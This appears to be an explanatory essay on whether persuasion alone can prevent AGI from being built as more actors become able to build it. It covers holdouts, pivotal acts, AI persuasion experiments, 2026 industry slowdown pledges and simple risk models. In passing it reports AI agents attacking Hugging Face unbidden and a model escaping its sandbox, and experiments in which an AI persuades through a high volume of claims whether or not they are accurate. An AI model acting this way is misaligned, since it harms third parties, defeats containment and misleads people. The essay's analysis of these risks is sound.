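# Unpersuadable holdouts and the growing number of actors able to build AGI

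## The argument and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers believe that nobody yet knows how to build one safely, and that an unsafe one could kill everyone. One response is to try to persuade the people who might build AGI not to. Would that be enough even in the best case, where every leading developer came to agree that AGI is too dangerous to build?

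There is an argument that an agreement among the leading developers not to build AGI would not be enough to prevent it, because they are only the first who could build it. Others would become able to later, and eventually one of them would go ahead. If that is right, restraint can't rest on agreement forever, and at some point somebody has to stop the people who don't agree.

Training and running a large AI system takes a huge amount of arithmetic. Developers mostly do this arithmetic, called "compute", on graphics processing units (GPUs), and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. In this argument, a capable actor is a state, firm or group that has, at a given date, the money, chips, skill and data to build AGI. A group that cannot build AGI this year may be a capable actor in ten years. A holdout is a capable actor that does not restrain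 itself after hearing the case for restraint.

Persuasion here means changing what an actor believes or wants through argument, evidence or demonstration, without threats or payments. Policing means detecting forbidden work and stopping it, whether or not the people doing it agreed to the rule.

An actor can accept every warning about the danger and still be a holdout. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, persuaded Einstein that it was dangerous, and they wrote to President Roosevelt. Nick Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that once the US government took the danger seriously, it set out to build the bomb as quickly as possible.

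### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A single unsafe AGI, built by anyone anywhere, can do catastrophic harm to everyone.
2. At any given time, some capable actors will not be persuaded to hold back.
3. The cost of building AGI keeps falling, so the number of capable actors keeps growing.
4. Therefore agreement alone fails in time, and restraint has to rest more and more on policing.

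The claim about falling costs is the most empirical of these. Chip prices are on record, and researchers can estimate how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance changes from year to year. The claim still requires some extrapolation, because nobody knows what AGI costs. The claim about holdouts is partly empirical, because anyone can look at who refuses today, but how future actors will respond to future evidence is a matter of judgement. The claim that one unsafe AGI could harm everyone is also a judgement, and it is hard to test because the people who believe it think a failed test would leave no survivors.

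That first premise depends on AGI being hard to make safe. If the ordinary way of building AGI produced a system that reliably did what its makers intended, most latecomers would build something harmless. Someone could still order an obedient AGI to do terrible things, and Bostrom thinks there are always a few people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. But the argument would then require a malicious holdout, and those are presumably rare, whereas if safety is hard, it requires only a careless or overconfident one.

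The list also leaves out some steps. Falling costs add capable actors but not necessarily holdouts, since the newcomers might be as open to persuasion as the incumbents. The argument therefore has to assume that the growing group will include at least one holdout. It also skips a step between "persuasion fails" and "policing is necessary", because its definition of persuasion excludes payments and threats. An actor that no argument will move may still stop for money or out of fear of the consequences, and policing is for whoever remains after that. Finally, the conclusion has no date. "Fails in time" could mean three years or fifty, and these call for very different policies.

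### Yudkowsky's statement of it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a numbered list of reasons he expects AGI to kill everyone, includes a compact version of the argument. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked for many years on alignment, roughly the problem of getting an advanced AI to pursue what its makers intend.

The fourth item on the list is that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. Weaker actors, each with a smaller share of the world's computing power, will follow. If the powerful actors all refrain from building AGI, that "just delays this time limit". The limit goes away only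 if hardware and software progress both halt completely worldwide.

He gives no derivation for the two years or the five actors, which are best read as illustrating how the group widens. His argument depends mainly on the claim that a pause would be "only a delay." Whether that is a serious objection to a pause depends on how long the safety work takes. A reader who thinks alignment needs another ten years of work could accept everything in the fourth item and still regard a ten-year pause among the leading developers as a complete success.

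Yudkowsky thinks solving alignment will take very long, for a reason he gives in the preceding item. Researchers usually solve hard problems by trying things, failing and trying again. With AGI, he argues, they can experiment freely on weak systems, but a serious mistake with a system strong enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to try again. He thinks people would solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that a textbook from a century in the future would probably let them build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months. He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. To reject his version of the first premise, someone therefore has to argue that developers can meet even that standard on the first dangerous try. It isn't enough to point out that no technology is perfectly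 safe.

A persuaded developer might also choose a middle course and build only weak, harmless systems. Yudkowsky replies that a sponge is harmless too, but building one does nothing to stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. Facebook AI Research, the lab of the company now called Meta, is his only named example of a likely holdout. He chose it because, as he wrote in 2022, its leaders "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety". This is thin evidence for the second premise, because people who disdained the subject in 2022 might still change course after a frightening demonstration. But his argument doesn't depend on the holdout being Facebook.

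### The earlier version

Yudkowsky had made a related point in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. He proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. The name refers to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

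This is a joke, and neither number is based on data, but the passage around it describes a mechanism that the 2022 list doesn't spell out. More computing power reduces the amount of theory a person needs to build an AI, because brute force can stand in for understanding, but in Yudkowsky's view it doesn't help make the AI safe. If that is right, the actors who join as costs fall will tend to understand less about what they are building than the pioneers did, which is worse than just having more actors. His view that computing power doesn't help with safety is open to doubt, because safety researchers also run experiments on large models, and cheaper compute lets them run more.

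The chapter also sorts strategies for reducing risk by how much cooperation they need. A single group can carry out a local strategy with enough money and talent. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to go along, as laws or professional norms can. A unanimous strategy fails if even one party defects. Yudkowsky wrote that halting a technology tends to require an "impossible unanimous strategy". He added that majorities are enough only where a single defector can't cause a global catastrophe, and that this is a fact about the technology, which nobody gets to choose. The first premise of the argument amounts to the claim that a single defector could cause such a catastrophe with AI.

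He thought the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence would probably determine what happened afterwards. He therefore concluded that the best plan was a local one rather than policing, with somebody making sure that the first such AI was friendly. The argument that spreading capability calls for policing is closer to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be destroyed unless there is unprecedented preventive policing or global governance.

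### Pivotal acts, and persuasion as one of them

By 2022 Yudkowsky's local plan had become the demand for a "pivotal act". *AGI Ruin* describes this as an action the first group with AGI takes, while very few groups have it, to prevent everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take.

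The term's official meaning is broader. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines a pivotal act as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict so that people don't apply the term to any vaguely useful work. Curing cancer doesn't count, because the danger from AI would be just as great afterward. One example that does is using a limited AI to copy fifty human researchers into computers and run them at ten thousand times normal speed, which would give them what felt like centuries to work on alignment while months passed for everyone else. The strictness has had mixed success, and *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* is partly a complaint that most people picked up the phrase from context and never read the entry.

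Arbital explains the idea with a deck of cards. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are fatal ones, and the research world keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card is pivotal if it stops the deal or turns most of the remaining black aces red. A card that slows the dealing by one percent is not pivotal. In this analogy, persuading today's leading developers to stop would slow the deal, possibly by much more than one percent, but it would leave the black aces in the deck.

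Most candidates for a pivotal act are alarming. Burning GPUs, for example, means destroying other people's property in other countries, and Andrew Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that an institution harms itself merely by espousing such a plan. Persuasion by AI is an attractive alternative because an AI that only talks needs no weapons or control over machinery. It could put the case for restraint to far more people than human advocates can reach, with more patience and a better command of the facts. If it convinced everyone able to build AGI, nobody would need to coerce anyone.

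Yudkowsky brings the idea up only to dismiss it, and doesn't say whose it is. He describes using GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released, to supply Twitter with scientifically literate arguments about everything and so improve how the public forms its beliefs. He thinks this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook AI Research.

Yudkowsky denies that there is any "pivotal weak act", meaning one that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. If such an act existed, he asks, why would anyone have to wait for AI to do it? The same reasoning applies to persuasion. An AI that argues about as well as a good human advocate will get about the same results, and human advocates have not won over the holdouts. Yudkowsky counts a system as dangerous once it can treat humans as "manipulable machinery" and has any two-way channel to them, which would include an AI that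 can change the minds of people who don't want their minds changed. Its makers would have to solve alignment before they could safely switch it on.

The dilemma has a gap in the middle. An AI might argue no better than a good human and still have much more effect, because it can hold millions of conversations at once and never gets tired. Yudkowsky asserts that nothing in this middle range is strong enough, but doesn't show it. The growth in the number of capable actors is a harder problem for the proposal. He writes that if someone stopped Facebook, "some eager open-source collaborative" would destroy the world a year later. A persuading AI would have to win over the collaborative as well, and then each new group that became capable, without a single failure, for as long as costs kept falling.

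Instead of convincing every future builder of AGI, it could be enough to persuade enough governments to watch the builders and stop them. Arbital lists a unified world government that monitors dangerous technologies as borderline pivotal. But here persuasion is a means to policing, and the holdout problem moves from laboratories to states. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) suggests that many states and companies could together build a network of devices to shut down any computers that appear to be running rogue AI. In a comment on it, Yudkowsky asked what sort of violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers.

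## Which actors persuasion does not reach

The amount of force a plan for restraint needs depends on why the remaining actors refuse to stop. Some would stop if they saw better evidence, others would stop if their rivals did, and a few would not stop for anything.

The table sorts holdouts by what blocks persuasion. Most real actors belong in more than one row.

| What blocks persuasion | What could move the actor | What remains for force |
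|---|---|---|
| Judges the risk small | Evidence, especially from incidents | Anyone still confident when able to build AGI |
| Accepts the risk but expects rivals to go ahead | Assurance that rivals have stopped | Little, if the assurance is credible |
| Gains privately while others bear the risk | Payment, liability, fines, prison | Anyone who thinks the prize is worth the penalty |
| Distrusts the messenger or values independence | Findings by its own experts, equal terms, trade, sanctions | States that refuse inspection on any terms |
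| Wants destruction | Deradicalisation, years in advance | Nearly everyone left |
| Agrees in public and continues in secret | A high chance of detection | Whatever inspectors find |

### Disbelief, rivalry and private gain

Evidence sometimes persuades an actor who judges the risk small. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing AI down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. The arguments for caution had been around for years, but two developments had changed his mind by September 2026. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

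Amodei has been only partly persuaded. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He is therefore a holdout, even though he takes the danger seriously. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That leaves it unclear what evidence would make Anthropic stop. Yudkowsky would add that conclusive evidence may arrive too late for anyone to use it.

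Other people in the industry accept the danger but continue because they expect everyone else to. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as Business Standard reported in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi interprets Amodei as arguing similarly in January 2026 that others would go ahead regardless. More argument about the danger does not help with people in this position, because they already accept it and need to know what their rivals are doing.

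Private gain is a harder obstacle because it can remain even when people agree on the facts. Suppose a founder thinks that launching an AGI has a one percent chance of killing everyone and will otherwise make him extremely rich. He faces a one percent chance of his own death, but the expected loss for a world of eight billion people is 80 million lives. He can accept all of the safety researchers' numbers and still want to take the bet, because nearly all of the expected loss falls on people who had no say in it.

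Payment could in principle change a holdout's mind, but the sums are discouraging. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic has advertised a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion. That figure is a sales pitch rather than a profit forecast, but anyone trying to buy out a holdout would be bidding against hopes of that size. Paying latecomers to stay out would cost less per actor, but it would reward people for becoming able to build AGI.

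Threats work better on firms, because a firm has assets and its executives can go to prison. But threats still depend on somebody noticing the misconduct. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Boeing did this even though aviation already had regulators and courts.

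### Distrust, destruction and secrecy

A government may reject a warning because of who gives it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that after Amodei's September essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposed slowdown as an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance. The suspicion had some basis, because Amodei also backed restrictions on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

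Americans distrusted Amodei too. Karpf complained that Amodei proposed slowing the race down while his own company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine.

Better arguments and a more persuasive AI don't overcome distrust of their source. A Chinese official has at least as much reason to distrust an American company's chatbot as to distrust its chief executive. Chinese officials would probably be more receptive if Chinese scientists reproduced an alarming result in their own laboratories, or if the proposed limits bound both countries equally. But a government can believe the warning, trust the messenger and still refuse to let foreigners inspect its data centres because it values its independence. Other countries are then left with trade, aid and sanctions, or force as a last resort.

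Warnings that AGI could be destructive make it more attractive to people who want destruction. Threats hardly work on these people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", because they are already willing to sacrifice a great deal. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, points out that the membership of this group can change. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* suggests asking which experiences turn people into would-be destroyers, and proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of them. If so, deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarianism would shrink the group without surveillance.

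His main illustration is Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which an astrophysicist invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional case is weak support for "a significant fraction". The more modest claim, that society helps create the people who would destroy it, is plausible. Persuasion could therefore help if it reaches people many years before they are anywhere near building an AGI, but anyone it misses has to be physically stopped.

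An actor that agrees in public but continues in secret poses a different problem, because persuasion appears to have worked. A campaign that counts signatures will count this actor as a success. Further argument won't help, since the actor already claims to agree, and a payment may fund the hidden project. Only a good chance of detection gives such an actor a reason to stop.

### Rogue states, reckless firms and small groups

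A rogue state is likely to present several of these obstacles at once. Its leaders distrust foreigners and expect them to cheat, and they have the territory and secret police to hide a project. Evidence can still matter, because a dictator who believes that an unsafe AGI would kill him has a selfish reason to hold back. The case for restraint therefore has to convince him that alignment is hard. Telling him that AGI would be powerful makes things worse, because if he believes it would obey him, he has a selfish reason to hurry. If he remains unconvinced, stopping him means sabotage or war, and he may be well defended.

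A reckless firm is much easier to stop than a government. It needs buildings, electricity, staff and large numbers of chips, all inside some country whose government can send inspectors or cut the power. If the firm's managers can't be persuaded, the law may still stop them. The exception is a firm whose government wants it to go ahead, in which case the government is the real holdout.

Small groups can't build AGI today, so we can only guess what they would do. Yudkowsky's "eager open-source collaborative" would presumably consist mostly of sincere people who judge the risk small, and evidence could persuade many of them. But no one in such a group can bind the other members to a decision. If nine out of ten become frightened and leave, the tenth still has the code. There is no obvious person to pay, and threats work only on members the authorities can find. A few groups would intend to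 cause harm, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. Careless and murderous groups might look much the same from outside until late, so a government that wanted to stop the murderous ones would have to watch both.

### What AI persuasion has achieved in experiments

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the best measurements of AI persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments, publicly fixing their plans before collecting data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

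In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic, and the persuasive effect was how much more the participants' agreement changed than the control group's.

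The human debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
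|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers, recruited at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

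Anyone who hopes to use AI to argue for restraint has a problem, because a company that wants to build AGI can use the same tool to argue persuasively that AGI is safe, even if it isn't.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased giving by 21.3 percent of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6 percent.

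The result most relevant to holdouts is that 48 percent of people who initially opposed the proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI's lead was also larger among people who started out less favourable, though Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who already agree have less room to move. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that people are immune to persuasion just because they oppose a proposal.

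These results are still weak evidence about the last refuser. If 48 percent of opponents change sides, a second round of conversations would start with the 52 percent who resisted the first, and it might not persuade the same share of them. An average can rise a long way without the most stubborn person changing his mind, and even one such person is a problem if he can build an AGI.

The participants had also chosen to take part and were paid about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not opt into such a conversation may respond differently, and a holdout can refuse or end the conversation. The participants gave up at most a pound by changing their minds, whereas a laboratory that stops developing AGI gives up its business.

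Most of the persuasive effect also faded within months. When the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, a new chance to donate about four and a half months later showed no detectable effect. Someone persuaded not to build AGI has to stay persuaded for as long as they are able to build it. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that.

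An AI system built to study one particular refuser might persuade them better than a general one, but the evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews one set of experiments in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which tailoring added only a little. Even perfect tailoring would mostly help against disbelief, and it can't assure a racing laboratory that its rivals have stopped.

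These experiments do lend some support to using persuasion to bring about policing. In them, AI changed ordinary citizens' views on public policy, and citizens can elect governments that would restrain a laboratory by law.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested whether persuasion works on the people closest to building AGI. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

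The signatories did not ask for a pause, and some doubted even what they did ask for. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. So fewer than the 1,171 people who signed had accepted any particular limit.

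Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

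Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* records what the others said. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw the "right path forward" in the essay and connected it to his own plan for a body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

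Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented. Yudkowsky had named Meta's laboratory as the likely holdout four years earlier, which looks like a good prediction, although Meta's AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement. People at the same company can disagree, and the person in charge decides which position the company takes.

President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His stated fear was losing ground to China, so it sounds as if assurance about China could change his mind. At the end of September he and several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord depends on its signatories remaining willing to follow it,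 and that willingness is in doubt.

People's actions are more informative than their statements. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused the training of its most advanced models in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). That was almost a month before Amodei's essay, so the accident preceded the argument. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, at what it called a real competitive cost, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. By late November it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

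Anthropic is the better case for persuasion, because Amodei says no incident prompted its delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes the measures he announced on 30 November. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The evaluation group METR had begun assessing its models and practices. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than a hundred other employees were following.

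These changes are real but small. Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one he adopted. Olle Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI takes over improving AI. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days. Smaller-scale research also continued during the pretraining delay, recovering some of the lost time.

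Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new one, and that the company kept releasing products, including two models ten days before its shares began trading. The same sceptic believes the company did move something, but he was convinced by its share prospectus, not by Amodei's essay. The prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

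In 2026, persuasion and frightening events together led several leading developers to say they should slow down, and led two of them to do so for some weeks. None of the leaders who endorsed slowing down agreed to forgo AGI. OpenAI came closest, stating on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman also want limits on how far such a system may exceed human intelligence. But OpenAI still considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and under its commitment OpenAI itself judges when control is at risk.

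### Whether the holdouts would stop if others did

Critics of the argument can argue from the same record that many apparent holdouts may be conditional cooperators, who would stop if the others did. The July signatories described this situation. OpenAI complains that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. On this view, the problem is mostly that actors lack assurance that others would stop too, and it is a mistake to assume that everyone still building cannot be persuaded.

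In a simple model, two equally matched laboratories each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The racer gets less than 4 because the added danger outweighs the benefit of winning. If a laboratory thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is therefore better whenever *p* is above two thirds. Getting this laboratory to slow down doesn't require payment or threats, but someone has to convince it that its rival is likely enough to slow down too.

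Now let winning alone be worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whether the rival slows (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). Assurance that the rival will slow is useless here, and even makes cheating more attractive. Yet this laboratory also prefers everyone slowing to everyone racing (4 against 2), so it can sincerely sign a letter calling for coordination or ask for a law that would bind its rival. An observer therefore can't tell from a public appeal which kind of laboratory made it.

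A step that a company takes alone and to its own disadvantage is better evidence, so Anthropic's short delay deserves some weight. Anthropic will delay for 14 days whatever its rivals do. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of everyone, and the difference is a rough measure of how much of his restraint is conditional. An earlier Anthropic promise applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would always refuse.

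Conditional cooperation reduces the force needed, but policing is still necessary. Conditional cooperators want inspections to prove that others have stopped, and penalties for those who haven't. Amodei also concludes that policing is necessary, because he thinks only legislation can secure wide compliance. If most actors really are conditional cooperators, inspectors will find few violations and few penalties will be needed.

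Conditional restraint also makes each actor that will not stop on any terms more damaging. Amodei's restraint depends on authoritarian states not building AI first, so one government that refuses could lead Anthropic to resume development, and everyone whose restraint depends on Anthropic's could then do the same.

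## How the odds of restraint change with the number of actors

Restraint fails if even one capable actor goes ahead, so its odds depend on how many actors there are and how likely each is to go ahead. In a simple model, *N* actors can build AGI and each tries with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The probability that all of them refrain is then (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which falls as *N* grows.

The table below sets *p* at 2 percent as an illustration, not an estimate. The number is generous because it assumes persuasion has already worked on 49 actors out of 50, while nearly every leading developer today is openly trying to build AGI. The last column adds policing, which stops a share *s* of the attempts.

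| Capable actors | Expected attempts | Chance that all refrain | Share of attempts police must stop for a 90% chance of no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 90% | None |
| 50 | 1 | 36% | 89.5% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.004% | 98.9% |
| 5,000 | 100 | Effectively zero | 99.9% |

With five actors, probably none will try to build AGI. With 500, the chance that none will try is about one in 24,000, even though each is just as reluctant.

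### What persuasion and policing have to achieve

The expected number of successful attempts is *N* × *p* × (1 − *s*). This has to be about 0.105 for a 90 percent chance that no attempt succeeds. Five hundred actors make ten attempts on average, so the police can miss only about one attempt in 95.

Persuasion lowers *p*, policing raises *s*, and falling costs raise *N*. Because the formula multiplies *p* by the share of attempts that police miss, halving either has the same effect. If persuasion cut *p* from 2 percent to 1 percent, the police could miss one attempt in 47 instead of one in 95. Without policing, persuasion would have to cut *p* to about 0.02 percent, or one actor in roughly 4,700.

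Policing also gets harder as the number of actors grows. About 490 of the 500 actors in the third row of the table would never try to build AGI, but inspectors don't know which ones, so they have to watch them all. An inspectorate with enough staff to watch 100 actors closely can cover all 50 in the second row, but only a fifth of the 500 in the third. If it chooses whom to watch at random, eight of the ten expected attempts will come from actors it isn't watching.

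Real actors don't all have the same *p*, and for a given average, the differences make restraint less likely. Suppose five actors have an average *p* of 20 percent. If they are all alike, they all refrain about a third of the time. If four would never try and the fifth certainly will, the average is the same but the chance of restraint is zero. A campaign can therefore lower the average a lot by persuading actors who were already doubtful, yet barely improve the odds of restraint. Any number of newcomers could join without reducing those odds if their *p* were really zero.

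The odds also depend on how long restraint has to last. If each actor has a 2 percent chance of trying in any one year, five actors have an even chance of producing an attempt within seven years. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) applied a similar model to engineered plagues. One parameter describes how lethal a civilization's biotechnology makes its population, and the other describes the population's psychology and society. Sotos estimated the first from PubMed publication data and found a median survival time for human civilization of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about the second.

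*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) shows how much such a result depends on *N*, the number of actors. If 180,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, the median lifespan of civilization would be 3.8 years. If the work also cost so much that only 2,755 organisations could do it, the median would be 251 years. The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption, and nobody knows the true rate for plagues or for AGI. But whatever the rate is, reducing the number of actors by a factor of 65 makes the median lifespan 65 times longer.

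Nobody knows *N* for AGI either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, with some programmes run by people who dismissed safety concerns. None of the 72 could build AGI in 2020. If all of them became able to, and each had a *p* of 2 percent, there would be a 23 percent chance that they would all refrain.

### Why halving the number of destroyers barely helps

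Bostrom thinks that halving the "apocalyptic residual," the people willing to destroy civilization, would remove only 5 or 10 percent of the risk from a technology that makes mass destruction easy, rather than half. This is because nobody knows in advance how destructive such a technology will be, and he treats each order of magnitude of destructiveness as about equally likely. One willing person would be enough to end civilization if each user could kill everyone on Earth, but it might take hundreds if each could destroy only a city.

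He doesn't show the arithmetic, but it is short. Let *R* be the number of willing people and *M* the number needed for disaster, so that disaster follows whenever *M* is no larger than *R*. Suppose *M* is equally likely to fall in any of the *k* orders of magnitude between 1 and *R*. Halving *R* prevents disaster only if *M* lies between *R*/2 and *R*. That interval is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude wide, so halving removes about 0.3/*k* of the risk, which is 10 percent if *k* is 3 and 5 percent if *k* is 6.

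Even this may be too optimistic. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. He counts the death of 15 percent of the world's population as the devastation of civilization. If each user could kill a million people, the weakest technology he considers here, 1,200 users would be enough. Halving the 8,000 would still leave 4,000, more than three times that number. Getting 5 or 10 percent requires assuming that far fewer people are both willing and able to use the technology.

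For AGI, the argument's first premise is that one unsafe system is enough, so *M* is one and the number of attempts is uncertain. The result is similar. If the expected number of attempts is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude from 0.1 to 100, the chance of at least one attempt is about 74 percent, and halving *p* lowers it to about 64 percent.

A campaign that persuades each actor equally well reduces the risk of an attempt far more if it happens before the number of capable actors has grown. With five actors, cutting *p* from 2 percent to 1 percent lowers the chance of an attempt from 9.6 percent to 4.9 percent, a reduction of nearly half. With 50 actors, the same cut removes 38 percent of the risk, and with 500 it removes less than 1 percent.

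Bostrom similarly thinks that when only a few states can cause a danger, making even a few powerful governments more peaceable could be very helpful and is easier than reforming nearly everyone in the residual. He also thinks that if only certain laboratories could use a dangerous technique at first, screening their staff more closely could reduce the risk for several years and allow time for other measures. Even when there are many actors, persuasion might help indirectly, because a somewhat more benevolent public might support stronger government controls.

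### When everyone means well

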